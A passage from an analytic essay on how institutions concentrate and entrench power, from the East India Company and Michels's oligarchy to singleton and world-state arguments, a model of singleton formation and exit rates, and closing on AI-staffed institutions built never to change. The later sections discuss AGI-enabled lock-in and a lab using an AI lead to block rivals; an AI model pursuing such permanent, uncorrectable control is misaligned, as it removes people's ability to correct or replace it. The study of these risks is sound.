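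That comparison favours the Mughals, since 1595 was close to the peak of prosperity under their rule and income per head fell for much of the next two centuries. Historians also disagree about how much of India's poverty to blame on the Company. Nogues-Marco concludes that its budgets support the nationalist charge of a "drain of wealth" to Britain. Morris D. Morris argued in 1963 that low productivity had held India back and that British rule brought order and better transport. On either view, supervision from London did not make the Company answerable to its subjects. Their most effective intervention was the revolt of 1857, and an institution that takes a war to change does not count as correctable.

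### What changed under the Crown

The new government kept most of the old taxes. Land supplied 78 per cent of the Company's revenue in 1787–88 and still 48 per cent in 1857–58, when opium, a Company monopoly since the 1770s, brought in another 22 per cent. The Permanent Settlement lasted into the twentieth century, and Bombay's land-revenue system was practically the same in 1914 as in 1858. Control of the money changed more. *Fiscal System and Policy from 1858 to 1947* explains that Bombay, Bengal and Madras had managed their finances almost independently under the Company. During the first twenty years of Crown rule, the central government took exclusive control of customs, salt, opium and railway revenue.

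Parliament itself was reluctant to give up the profitable state monopoly on salt. The Company had inherited the monopoly, which supplied about a tenth of the revenue, from the Mughals. *A History of Indian Taxation* recounts that in 1853 the House of Commons voted to declare it unlawful because the Company no longer had the right to trade. The House of Lords struck out the clause, and the Commons gave way. The Crown went on taxing salt after 1858.

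The Crown changed the army more sharply because the troops had mutinied. *Fiscal Capacity and the Colonial State* attributes a general reorganisation of the army, the administration and public finance to the revolt. In 1851, only 17 per cent of the Company's troops were British. The Crown raised the share to about a third and moved the Company's European regiments into the British Army, but Indian taxpayers still paid for the whole force.

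The Crown completed legal work that the Company had begun. Thomas Macaulay's commission had drafted a penal code for British India in 1837, and the new government enacted a revised version in 1860. It then merged the Company's highest courts with the royal courts to form the High Courts. The Company had been sending yearly accounts since the 1780s, and the 1858 Act widened this duty by requiring a yearly report to Parliament on India's "moral and material progress". The India Office was still producing these reports in 1889.

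Famine policy did change, but in response to famines under the Crown rather than because of the transfer. About a million people died in Orissa in 1866, and more than five million in southern and western India between 1876 and 1878. The government appointed a famine commission only after the second famine. The commission's report came in 1880, more than twenty years after the transfer, and led to the Famine Codes, which told provincial officials how to recognise a coming famine and when to open relief works.

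The effect of the change in ruler is hard to measure because railways and the telegraph were spreading at the same time. Several quantitative studies also do not separate Company rule from Crown rule. *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) follows up earlier work by Iyer, which found that areas the British had ruled directly had fewer schools, health centres and roads than those they had ruled through Indian princes. *State capacity and the economic history of colonial India* (Roy, 2019) treats 1757 to 1947 as the history of one colonial state, which could raise more money than its predecessors but too little for adequate public investment. Nogues-Marco's budgets stop in 1858. The case for continuity therefore rests on the survival of particular taxes, laws and offices.

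### How far the firm became a state

The Company's history is good evidence for convergence of control. A commercial firm acquired an army, a tax system, courts and a civil service, and the Crown could take them over in 1858 without having to rebuild them. In the 1850s, tax revenue in British India was about 8.5 per cent of national output, the same share as in the United Kingdom.

But the Company did not develop these features independently. Its charter gave it sovereign powers, it took over much of its revenue system from the Mughals, and Parliament repeatedly pushed it towards government and away from trade. The case therefore cannot show what a firm would have become with no state above it. Competition between organisations did not always favour states. Phillips and Sharman point out that outside Europe this competition produced a greater variety of ruling bodies for two centuries, and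 that company-states often beat the state-run Portuguese empire in Asia.

The Company came to resemble a government more in its methods than in its aims. By 1833 it no longer traded, and its officials had many of the concerns of any government, but its shareholders were still paid first out of Indian revenue. When the Crown took over, it took on the obligation to pay them and continued to rule India from London with British interests in mind. The change from private to public ownership made less difference to Indians than one might expect, partly because neither owner answered to them.

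The Hudson's Bay Company had similar powers but used them very differently. Charles II chartered it in 1670 to trade in furs in what is now Canada. It could run civil and criminal courts, build forts, and raise armies and fleets, though it needed permission to make war on European powers. It governed for two centuries without building anything like the East India Company's state in India. Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire* reports Phillips and Sharman's explanation that isolation and a low profile helped it to thrive. It probably also mattered that the company depended almost entirely on Indigenous hunters and traders for its furs, so it had more to gain from keeping them as suppliers than from conquering people to tax them.

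The Hudson's Bay Company also gave up its territory more easily. By the 1860s officials in London and the Canadian colonies doubted that it could keep the United States from taking the land. The Canadian government bought out its rights and took over the territory in 1870, while the Company went on trading as an ordinary business. It could stop governing without losing its income because it had never depended on taxes. Nobody had consulted the people who lived there, however, and in 1869 the Métis of the Red River settlement, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, set up their own provisional government. They forced Canada to negotiate, and the settlement joined the country as the province of Manitoba.

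## Does every organisation end up run by a few?

The East India Company's stockholders elected its directors every year, but most took little interest in who those directors were. The sociologist Robert Michels thought that members of every large organisation end up in much the same position, even if they founded it to abolish oligarchy, or rule by a small group. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. Nozick and Olson treated a ruling organisation as a single actor, whereas Michels asked who controls it from within and concluded that a few people do, whether it is a party, a union or a state.

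### How a workers' party acquired rulers

Michels's main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which he belonged to from 1902 to 1907. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes it as the world's first socialist party with a million members. The party was committed to equality, so aristocratic principles could not explain why it had an elite. His account comes from *Political Parties* (1911), part of which later appeared as *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966).

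The process begins with size, because ten thousand people cannot meet regularly, hear a single speaker or look into every dispute, so they appoint delegates. At first they keep them under tight control. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, opened the accounts to every member, and made the chief collect every member's signature before he negotiated over wages. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot. These methods fell out of use as the work came to need legal knowledge, administrative skill and a talent for public speaking.

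Delegates, unlike ordinary members, learn these skills on the job. The German party widened the gap in 1906 by opening a school for officials in Berlin. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 101 already held posts in the movement or got them as soon as the course ended. The other 40 went back to manual work and tended to resent it.

Officials also know more than members about what the organisation is doing, because committees settle important questions in private and members receive summary reports. The German party's leaders controlled its newspapers too, and pressed dissenting colleagues to give up independent journals and publish in the official ones.

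In time, members come to depend on their leaders, and the leaders can exploit this by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after refusing to support a general strike that ordinary party members wanted. Voters re-elected all but three of them.

Most members are also content to let others do the work. Michels estimated that between a thirtieth and a tenth of a party's voters joined a local branch, and far fewer attended its meetings. In some German towns the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and members seldom objected or even noticed. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), following Olson, notes that the temptation to leave the work to others grows with an organisation's size.

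Michels thought that leaders' aims changed with their position, and that even the most revolutionary party would become conservative. This implies that leaders' aims converge, but only in a limited sense, since officials of very different organisations could each want their own to survive.

Michels conceded that members can replace their leaders and that leaders must at least appear to follow them. But he thought serious challenges nearly always came from rival leaders, whom the existing leaders tried to absorb. When a Young Socialist movement arose in Germany, the party and the unions set up a committee to guide it and gave themselves eight of the twelve seats. Michels also believed that educated and prosperous members control their leaders better than poor ones do. He concluded that democracy was the least of evils, although he later joined Mussolini's Fascist party.

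Michels's law combines two separate claims. The first, that a few people will do most of the governing in any large organisation, is hard to dispute. The second is that the rest cannot remove them. Whether an institution is correctable depends on the second claim, which Michels supported mainly with examples from parties he knew, without looking systematically for exceptions.

### The printers who voted their leaders out

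The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two lasting parties competed for the union's top offices, and challengers had repeatedly beaten sitting officers, while most American unions had one ruling group that rarely lost an election.

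Lipset and his colleagues credited this to a combination of conditions. The local unions were older than the national one and guarded their independence. Printers were well paid and respected, so a defeated officer could return to the print shop without losing much income or standing, and had less reason to cling to office. Members were also split fairly evenly between militants and moderates, which gave each party a stable base.

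The printers' social life mattered as well. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and lodges that the union's officers did not run. There they heard about union politics from people other than the officers, and learned to chair meetings and manage an organisation. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), summarise the book's explanation as a culture of participation that cut across levels of authority and experience.

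A handful of officers still ran the printers' union from day to day, which is consistent with Michels's first claim. The union contradicts his second claim, because its members had an organised alternative and used it. One union is enough to refute a law without exceptions, but it is poor evidence that other organisations could do the same. Nobody had designed most of these conditions, and Lipset and his colleagues did not think reformers could easily reproduce them. After computers took over typesetting, the union merged into a larger one in the 1980s.

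### Oligarchy without meeting halls

The internet removed some of the practical obstacles that Michels described. Thousands of people can now discuss a question without sharing a room, and anyone can read the records. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested whether the iron law still holds by studying wikis, which are websites that their readers can write and edit.

They began with 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia and kept the largest 1 per cent by number of contributors. Removing those with faulty data left 683, covering subjects from video games to the city of Seattle, with records of every edit from 2004 to April 2010. A wiki's administrators can delete pages and block users. The software sets no limit on their number and appointing one uses no resources, so a growing wiki could easily share out authority.

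Shaw and Hill compared the wikis week by week, allowing for their age and level of activity. They used three measures.

| Measure | What it stands for | Change as a wiki gains contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of a new administrator | Whether the ruling group stays open | Odds 19% lower when contributors multiply by about 2.7 |
| Administrators' edits to pages on rules and policy | Whether the ruling group does more of the governing | About 2% more when contributors double |
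| Administrators' reversals of edits by experienced contributors | Whether leaders' aims depart from members' | About 3% more when contributors double |

All three moved in the direction Michels would have predicted. Edits to the policy pages by non-administrators did not rise in the same way. In the Seattle wiki, contributors and edits grew steadily until 2010, but nobody had become an administrator since late 2005.

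The second and third effects are very small. The article's text gives them as 3 and 5 per cent for every 1 per cent growth in contributors, but the coefficients in its results imply about 0.03 and 0.05 per cent. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that the effects amount to fractions of an edit per week on a typical wiki, and that members might not feel them as a shift into oligarchy.

These are also imperfect measures of what Michels had in mind. An administrator who reverses an experienced contributor's edit may be protecting the wiki's quality rather than a private interest. The appointment figures measure how hard it is to join the ruling group, not whether members could remove it. Unhappy contributors can also leave and take the text with them, because its licence lets anyone copy it. The subjects of a state have no such option, so some people may tolerate rulers on a fan site whom they would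 resist elsewhere. The study is good evidence that authority tends to concentrate even when it is easy to share, but weak evidence that this does much harm.

Studies of Wikipedia, which Wikia's founders used as their model, give mixed evidence on oligarchy. Konieczny (2009) found many factors that prevented or slowed it there. Price (2016), in *Wikipedia Is Basically A Corporate Bureaucracy, According To New Study*, reports later research in which newcomers rarely reached the top group of editors. The wiki study also found some communities much more democratic than average, but its method could not explain why.

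Recent work examines groups of AI agents, which are programs that pursue tasks with little supervision. Moltbook is a social network for such agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that influence there gathers around agents that provide important system services, which resembles Michels's point about indispensable officials. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that attention was distributed about as unequally as in human online communities, but cautions that nobody can fully verify how far the agents act on their own. However, *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society* (2026) found that, without a central moderator, agents posted more corrections when others' posts sounded more like instructions. These studies bear on Michels's first claim more than his second, because unequal influence is not the same as secure tenure of an office.

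*The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) comes closer to the second by asking whether AI agents will set up rival centres of authority when an existing one treats them badly. It cites research on fishers, who often formed one group that included everyone when monitoring was easy, and many smaller groups when there was no monitoring. If that holds more widely, easier surveillance would favour large organisations and leave their members fewer alternatives.

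### A law or a tendency

The evidence supports a tendency towards oligarchy rather than a law. *Michels, Robert*, a reference entry on the sociologist, similarly describes his thesis as one of strong oligarchic tendencies that are a "serious if not insuperable obstacle" to democratic values. Constitutional design would be pointless if oligarchy were inevitable, but if it is only a tendency, it matters what has held it back.

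The printers' case suggests that members need an organised opposition, sources of news that their leaders do not control, and leaders who would not suffer much from losing office. Michels would add education. Formal rules seem to do much less by themselves. The Italian farm workers had strict rules, and Michels observed that laws passed to restrain leaders weaken, leaving the leaders as strong as before. An organisation that employed everyone, owned the press and had no rivals would lack nearly all these conditions, however democratic its constitution.

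### Rule by managers

James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, extended the argument from single organisations to whole societies. In *The Managerial Revolution* and an article from the same year, *The Theory of the Managerial Revolutions* (Burnham, 1941), he argued that capitalism was giving way to rule by managers rather than to socialism. He used "managers" to mean production executives, engineers, plant coordinators and the heads of government bureaus. He thought they already ran industry, while its owners withdrew into finance or idleness. In his view, their rise would be complete once the state owned the factories and they, together with political officials, controlled the state.

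Burnham saw different countries moving toward rule by managers in different ways. Soviet Russia had destroyed its capitalists and then subdued its workers, while Nazi Germany had subdued its workers first and was now stripping its capitalists of power. He saw Roosevelt's New Deal as a more primitive version, in which authority moved from Congress to administrative boards. He thought a society's starting point would affect the order of events but not who ended up in charge. Burnham left open whether managerial societies might eventually develop some kind of democracy, though not a parliamentary one.

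His theory produced definite forecasts, most of which failed.

| Burnham's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Germany would fight the Soviet Union only after defeating Britain | Germany invaded in June 1941 with Britain undefeated |
| The Soviet Union would crack apart, its halves falling towards Europe and East Asia | It won the war and lasted until 1991 |
| Three super-states would form around Germany, Japan and the United States | Germany and Japan lost the war and came under occupation |
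| Private capitalists and parliaments would lose power everywhere | Both survived in the West, and Russia returned to private ownership in the 1990s |

The last failure does the most damage to the theory, because it concerns the managerial revolution itself and not the fortunes of one war.

George Orwell reviewed this record in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946) and found that Burnham always predicted that whatever was happening as he wrote would continue. With German troops outside Moscow, Burnham predicted that the Soviet Union would break up, but in 1944, with Soviet troops advancing, he predicted that it would conquer all of Eurasia. Orwell blamed a worship of power, which he said makes whoever is winning look invincible and slow changes look sudden. He also complained that Burnham never asked why people want power. Orwell argued that class divisions had once been unavoidable because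 most people had to do exhausting manual work, but machines had removed that reason, so past oligarchies did not show that future ones were inevitable.

Orwell accepted much of Burnham's diagnosis. He agreed that industrial and financial power had become more concentrated, that individual shareholders mattered less, and that a class of technicians and bureaucrats was growing. He also made one of Burnham's mistakes by assuming that capitalism was doomed.

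Orwell's most useful objection is that rulers whom nobody can correct eventually make a mistake that destroys them. His example was Germany's attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting and America was preparing to, a folly he thought most likely in a country where public opinion had no power. But that mistake destroyed the German regime only because foreign armies could defeat it, and a singleton would face no foreign armies.

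### Why organisations copy one another

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered a less dramatic explanation of why firms and public bodies look alike. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* reports that Powell had watched colourfully dressed students hurry to change into business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews. The pair's 1983 article, republished as *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), argued that organisations in an established field grow alike even when this does not make them more efficient. The sociologist Max Weber had earlier argued that bureaucracy spreads because it is efficient.

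They identified three pressures. The first is coercion by bodies an organisation depends on, such as a government that requires certain accounts or a large customer that insists on certain procedures. The second is imitation, in which managers who are unsure what to do copy organisations that seem successful or legitimate. The third is professional norms, which spread through training and networks, so lawyers or accountants with similar educations tend to approach a problem the same way wherever they work.

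The article derived hypotheses from these pressures, for instance that organisations which deal more with the state will grow more alike. It did not test them (AcaWiki's summary, *The iron cage revisited*). The East India Company fits the first pressure fairly well, since Parliament required it to submit accounts and later to stop trading.

Jens Beckert argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) that the same pressures can also make institutions less alike. He accepts that powerful outsiders sometimes impose their own model, as the United States did in Germany and Japan after 1945. But colonial powers gave their subjects political rights quite unlike those at home. Institutions also tend to resist change because the people who receive resources from them benefit from keeping them. Beckert concludes that power makes institutions more alike only under certain conditions,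 among them a ruler who wants this and has local allies able to carry it out.

The resemblance between today's companies and governments is therefore limited evidence of what a future ruler would be like. Coercion and imitation make organisations alike when they have superiors, customers or successful neighbours. An organisation that ruled alone would have none of these. It might keep the departments, accounts and professional habits it acquired on the way up, but it would face much less outside pressure to resemble any other organisation.

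## The argument that the world will come under one authority

No company or state has ever ruled the whole world. In 2005, Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, which is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single authority at the highest level. He thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, but gives no date. It would be true even if the singleton collapsed after fifty years, so it is much weaker than the claim that one authority would rule for most of the future.

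### Why a singleton might form

Bostrom starts from a long trend towards larger political organisation. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, later in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and international organisations. Extending the trend leads to a single world order, or singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI might help one to form. Cryptography might hinder the formation of a singleton that relied on strong central control, because people could keep more of their dealings private.

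A singleton could also solve problems that rival powers cannot. States in an arms race pay for weapons even if they never use them, and no state can safely stop first. A race to colonise space might waste far more. Hanson modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) and concluded that the colonists would burn up resources that a coordinated civilisation could have saved, because those who use more resources to travel faster reach new territory first. A single authority could make everyone slow down. In a 1998 email, *Singleton and programming*, Bostrom wrote that such a wasteful race was incompatible with a singleton, but that the hypothesis left open what a singleton would be efficient at. It might coordinate the world for its inhabitants' benefit or only for its ruler's.

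Bostrom also worries that one state or small group could gain a decisive technological lead and take enormous resources for itself. A singleton formed before then might share them more fairly. If competition favoured ways of life that nobody would want, a singleton could also change which traits succeed.

Even if a world authority would be useful, there is no guarantee that anyone will create one. Olson doubted that large groups obtain order by agreement, and the world's nearly two hundred states might also fail to. Bostrom expects support for a world authority to grow if the problems it would address become more obvious, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars, although neither came close to being a singleton.

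A single authority could also arise without agreement. An agency that made a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could use its lead to stop others from catching up, and the first company or government to build AGI might be in that position. Shared values could produce a single authority too, rather than result from one. Bostrom imagines that all sufficiently advanced cultures might come to accept the same values, in which case he would count them together as one agency.

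His main argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no rival, refuge or better example remains. He adds that a singleton might need extra layers of bureaucracy, and that an attempt to create one by force could start a war between great powers, though trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. If people conclude that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, their resistance may make a singleton less likely. Scholars already seem wary of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, practically nobody in the academic debate supports a centralised world government with the coercive powers of a state.

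### From half a million units to 193

In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked around 1500 BC at about half a million, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193. If the number fell at a steady proportional rate, it halved roughly every 310 years and would reach one around the year 4350.

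Carneiro also argued that political units merge when the losers of a war have nowhere to go. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose village of about 145 people governed itself. Their farming produced more per unit of land and labour than that of the Inca, who ruled some ten million people, so a surplus of food could not be enough to create a state. Warfare could not be enough either, because villages fought in both the Amazon and Peru. But in the Amazon forest a defeated village could move away and farm elsewhere. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow valleys between desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, the losers had to stay and submit, and the winners came to rule several villages, then the whole valley.

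Large units therefore form where people cannot leave. States now claim nearly all habitable land, so the whole Earth has come to resemble one of those valleys, and Carneiro called the trend towards a world state irresistible. He expected it to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He also thought conquest would play some part, because he believed societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2009) cites an earlier paper of his for a much bolder prediction, around 2300.

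The political scientist Rein Taagepera used an "effective number" of states, which gives more weight to large ones, whereas a simple count treats China and Monaco as equals. The effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's land or people. If one state held half the world's land and five others held a tenth each, the effective number would be 3.3 rather than 6. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), Taagepera found that over 5,000 years the effective number had fallen from close to a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population.

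*How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) projects the growth of the largest states into the future, and another chapter of the same book, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, does the same for the effective number of states. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) fits a curve to 12,000 years of political integration across 289 archaeological traditions.

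| Source | Trend extended into the future | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | Effective number of states, by area and population | About 4000 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Effective number by area | About 3700 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Effective number by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Area of the largest state | About 4400 |
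| Taagepera and Nemčok | Most populous state's share of humanity | About 5300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Level of political integration | By 5000 |

The projected dates differ by up to 1,600 years, although most are based on the same 5,000 years of history. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that projections are not predictions.

Recently, though, the number of states has risen. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today. Some of the newcomers were existing states that joined late, but most came from the break-up of empires and federations. In *More People and Yet Fewer States* (2024), the opening chapter of their book, Taagepera and Nemčok acknowledge that the number has risen over the past hundred years. But they find similar reversals throughout history and expect more, since a single century has often been enough to transform the number and size of states. The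 rise since 1945 therefore doesn't refute a trend towards fewer states over millennia. But such reversals also make that trend almost no guide to the next century or two, the period that matters most to anyone worried about AI.

### Wendt's argument from war and recognition

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) tries to explain why the process should end in a single state. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guesses that one will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date. Such a state could enforce its decisions through national armies, without a single army or leader, and local politics could continue. A completed European Union extended to the whole world would meet his definition.

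One half of his argument concerns weapons. States arm themselves because they have no higher authority to rely on, a condition that international relations theorists call anarchy. Each state gains by having better weapons than its neighbours, which makes war steadily more destructive. Now that nuclear missiles exist, a state can no longer protect its people by defending its borders.

Wendt doesn't think fear would be enough to bring the world under one authority. Nuclear powers can deter one another and may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. People who distrust one another also have little reason to sign a contract until something exists to enforce it.

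Wendt therefore adds the desire for recognition, an idea he takes from the philosopher Hegel. To recognise people is to accept that their standing limits what one may do to them. Those who lack recognition will struggle for it when they can, and repressing them takes a lot of effort and resources. The dominant party also gains little, since a master can take little satisfaction in the respect of a slave whose opinion he considers worthless. Wendt concludes that only an order in which everyone recognises everyone else as an equal will be stable in the long run.

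Wendt describes five stages that end in a world state. In the first, a system of states, each state treats the others as enemies it may destroy. Eventually the rivals either exhaust themselves or fall to a conqueror whose victims rebel. States can avoid this by forming a society of states, whose members accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars, in which their citizens become less and less willing to die. If the members renounce war, they become a world society, although nobody has yet promised to help the victim of a state that breaks the rules. In a system of collective security, the members make that promise. Any member can still withdraw and rearm, so the weaker members press for an obligation that someone can enforce, and this produces the world state.

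The great powers have the least reason to agree to a single world authority. Wendt expects them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to small states and armed groups, and as smaller countries unite against the great powers. He also accepts that the process could skip stages or reverse for long periods. He thinks that if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the 1940s, the conquered peoples would eventually have broken free or won recognition as equals.

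Wendt's argument implies that aims converge, since any world state that lasted would have come to respect its subjects as equals, because a despotic one would break up. But this depends on whether the subjects can resist. Wendt admits that unequal orders have survived for long periods, and that people may be too weak to rebel or may have learned to think they deserve no better. He claims only that such orders fail in the long run. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge. Wendt's account of past empires doesn't rule this out, since none of them had such tools.

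Wendt counts the wave of new states after 1945 as evidence for his theory. Most people then lived in empires that did not treat them as full subjects, and he argues that they had to win recognition as nations before they could freely join anything larger. This may be true, but then both mergers and break-ups fit the theory, and without a deadline it is hard to see what would count against it.

Critics also objected to the word "inevitable". Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little except death lies beyond human choice. Wendt was a founder of constructivism, the school which holds that international politics depends heavily on what states believe about one another. Shannon argues that Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it, and that calling a world state inevitable distracts from the conditions that would make it possible. Wendt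 defended himself in the same issue of the journal, in *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005). His original article does leave room for choice about when and how a world state comes about. Shannon's objection is strongest against the last step, where Wendt has to assume that the great powers will not refuse for ever.

### Would it hold together?

Turchin and Gavrilets agree that war made states larger, and conclude that a world state would fail for that reason. Groups that cooperated well defeated groups that did not, so large societies grew up where people faced a dangerous enemy. Turchin and Gavrilets support this with a list of 65 empires that each covered more than a million square kilometres before 1800. More than 90 per cent arose in or beside the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi, where farmers and nomadic herders had long fought one another.

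A state that ruled everyone would have no outside enemy to unite it. Turchin and Gavrilets predict that it would quickly split into many parts. They saw a small example in the European Union, whose members seemed to find it harder to cooperate once the Soviet threat had gone. The Union has since lost Britain but has not broken up, so the example is weaker than it was in 2009. Turchin and Gavrilets have better evidence from older empires, though it shows where large states began rather than what kept them together.

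Past rulers also depended on subordinates who could desert them. The Carolingian empire collapsed in the ninth century. France had broken into at least 29 independent units by the end of that century and 55 a century later, mostly along the lines of its old duchies and counties. Carneiro describes the same weakness in Coosa, a chiefdom in what is now Georgia in the United States. Its paramount chief had left conquered chiefs in office, and by 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute. In Virginia, Powhatan avoided the problem by replacing conquered chiefs with his own brothers and sons.

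Hanson worries about slow decay more than sudden collapse. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he contrasts systems that renew themselves, such as competitive industries and whole ecosystems, with systems that tend to decay, such as individual firms, empires, legal codes and large computer programs. As programmers keep adding features to a program, its parts come to depend on one another, until every change takes so much work that it is easier to write a new program. Laws grow tangled similarly, and reformers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

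A decaying firm loses its customers to a younger one, so its industry can keep improving while the firm declines. A world government would have no younger rival to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether global institutions will be more like a competitive industry or a single ageing firm, and wonders whether keeping them simple, with few interdependent parts, would be enough to prevent decay. He already sees some loss of variety, since officials around the world belong to one community and hesitate to depart from its consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power.

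Without competitors, a decaying world government could rule badly for a very long time, and Hanson also expects it to become freer to suppress dissent. In another post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers the opposite danger, a government that is very good at pursuing bad goals.

### How the exit rate changes the answer

A simple model separates the chance that a singleton (a single organisation that rules the world) forms from the chance that it lasts. Let p be the yearly probability that a singleton forms when none exists, and let q, the exit rate, be the yearly probability that an existing one ends. The model assumes that both are constant.

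If p is the yearly chance that rule by one organisation begins when there is none, and q is the yearly chance that it ends once it exists, then such rule begins at a rate of p × (1 − s) per year and ends at a rate of q × s, where s is the share of all years spent under it. Over a very long time, it begins about as often as it ends, and setting the two rates equal gives s = p/(p + q).

Suppose that p is 0.1 per cent, so that the world goes 1,000 years on average between one singleton and the next.

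| Exit rate q | Average length of rule | Long-run share of time under one organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | About 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | About 91% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | About 99.9% |

The chance that at least one singleton forms within 5,000 years is above 99 per cent in every row. The claim that "it must happen eventually" is therefore almost certainly right in all four worlds, but a singleton exists only occasionally in the first and nearly all the time in the last. The long trend towards larger states is at most evidence about p. Turchin and Gavrilets in effect predict a high q. Wendt predicts a high q for an empire and a low q for a world state of equals, while Bostrom allows that q might be close to zero for any kind of singleton. An institution run by AI and built never to change is the most likely way for q to be that low.

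The exit rate also determines how much prevention can achieve. If people made p ten times smaller, the share in the first row would fall from about 5 per cent to 0.5. In the last row it would fall only from 99.9 per cent to 99. Prevention would still delay the first singleton, which would take 10,000 years to arrive on average instead of 1,000, but most of the long-run future would remain under one organisation.

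Real rates would not be constant. If p starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, perhaps because people get better at stopping would-be rulers, the chance that a singleton ever forms is only about 18 per cent, rather than a certainty. The exit rate might also change with age. Hanson cites research which found that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age, which fits the model, but also cites a study which found that ancient states became more vulnerable as they aged. The exit rate would fall over time for MacAskill's leaders, who use each secure decade to secure a longer period.

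Singletons would also differ in how fragile they are. Suppose 99 out of 100 last 50 years on average and the other lasts a million. The average lifespan is then about 10,000 years, and the long-run share of time under a singleton is about 91 per cent, even though nearly every singleton soon collapses. A series of short-lived world governments would therefore be poor evidence that the next one would fall too.

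Nobody can estimate either rate directly, because no singleton has ever existed and past empires all had neighbours. The model also leaves out extinction. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) note in *The Future of the Super-Cancer of the Biosphere* that their projections become moot if humanity's damage to the living world destroys humanity. The rates p and q would also become moot in that case.

Both low and high exit rates can be good or bad. A world republic whose citizens regularly voted out its leaders and amended its laws could have the same low q as a dictatorship that lasted equally long. The model also counts a peaceful return of power to independent states and a nuclear civil war as the same event, so a high q could reflect either.

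## An institution run by AI and built never to change

A world government could last for a million years only if its exit rate, the yearly chance that its rule ends, were close to zero. No human regime has come near that. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make such a low rate technically feasible. An institution staffed by AI systems instead of humans could spend at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, pursuing almost any aim its founders chose. This would require AI to remove whatever has ended human regimes so far.

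### Why regimes meant to last have ended

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, until foreign armies destroyed it. Bryan Caplan doubts that anything else would have ended it so soon. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he notes that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and that his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. If Hitler had listened to them, he would probably have ruled for life.

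*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) catalogues 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as ended when a country changes its basic rules about who can lead, so Iran's last two shahs, father and son, count as one regime and the clerics who took power in 1979 as another. The median regime lasted 14 years. In an average year, about 13 per cent of military regimes failed, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies.

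Even a 2 per cent yearly risk of failure is far too high for an institution meant to last, because its chance of surviving a thousand years would be about one in 600 million. For a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million years, its yearly risk would have to be no more than about one in 1.4 million.

More than half of the autocracies that fell were replaced by another autocracy. Democracy followed in fewer than one in five cases when a coup, uprising or invasion ended the regime, but in nearly three-quarters of cases when an election or a change of rules by insiders ended it. Geddes and colleagues caution that the same conditions may explain both the use of force and the failure to democratise.

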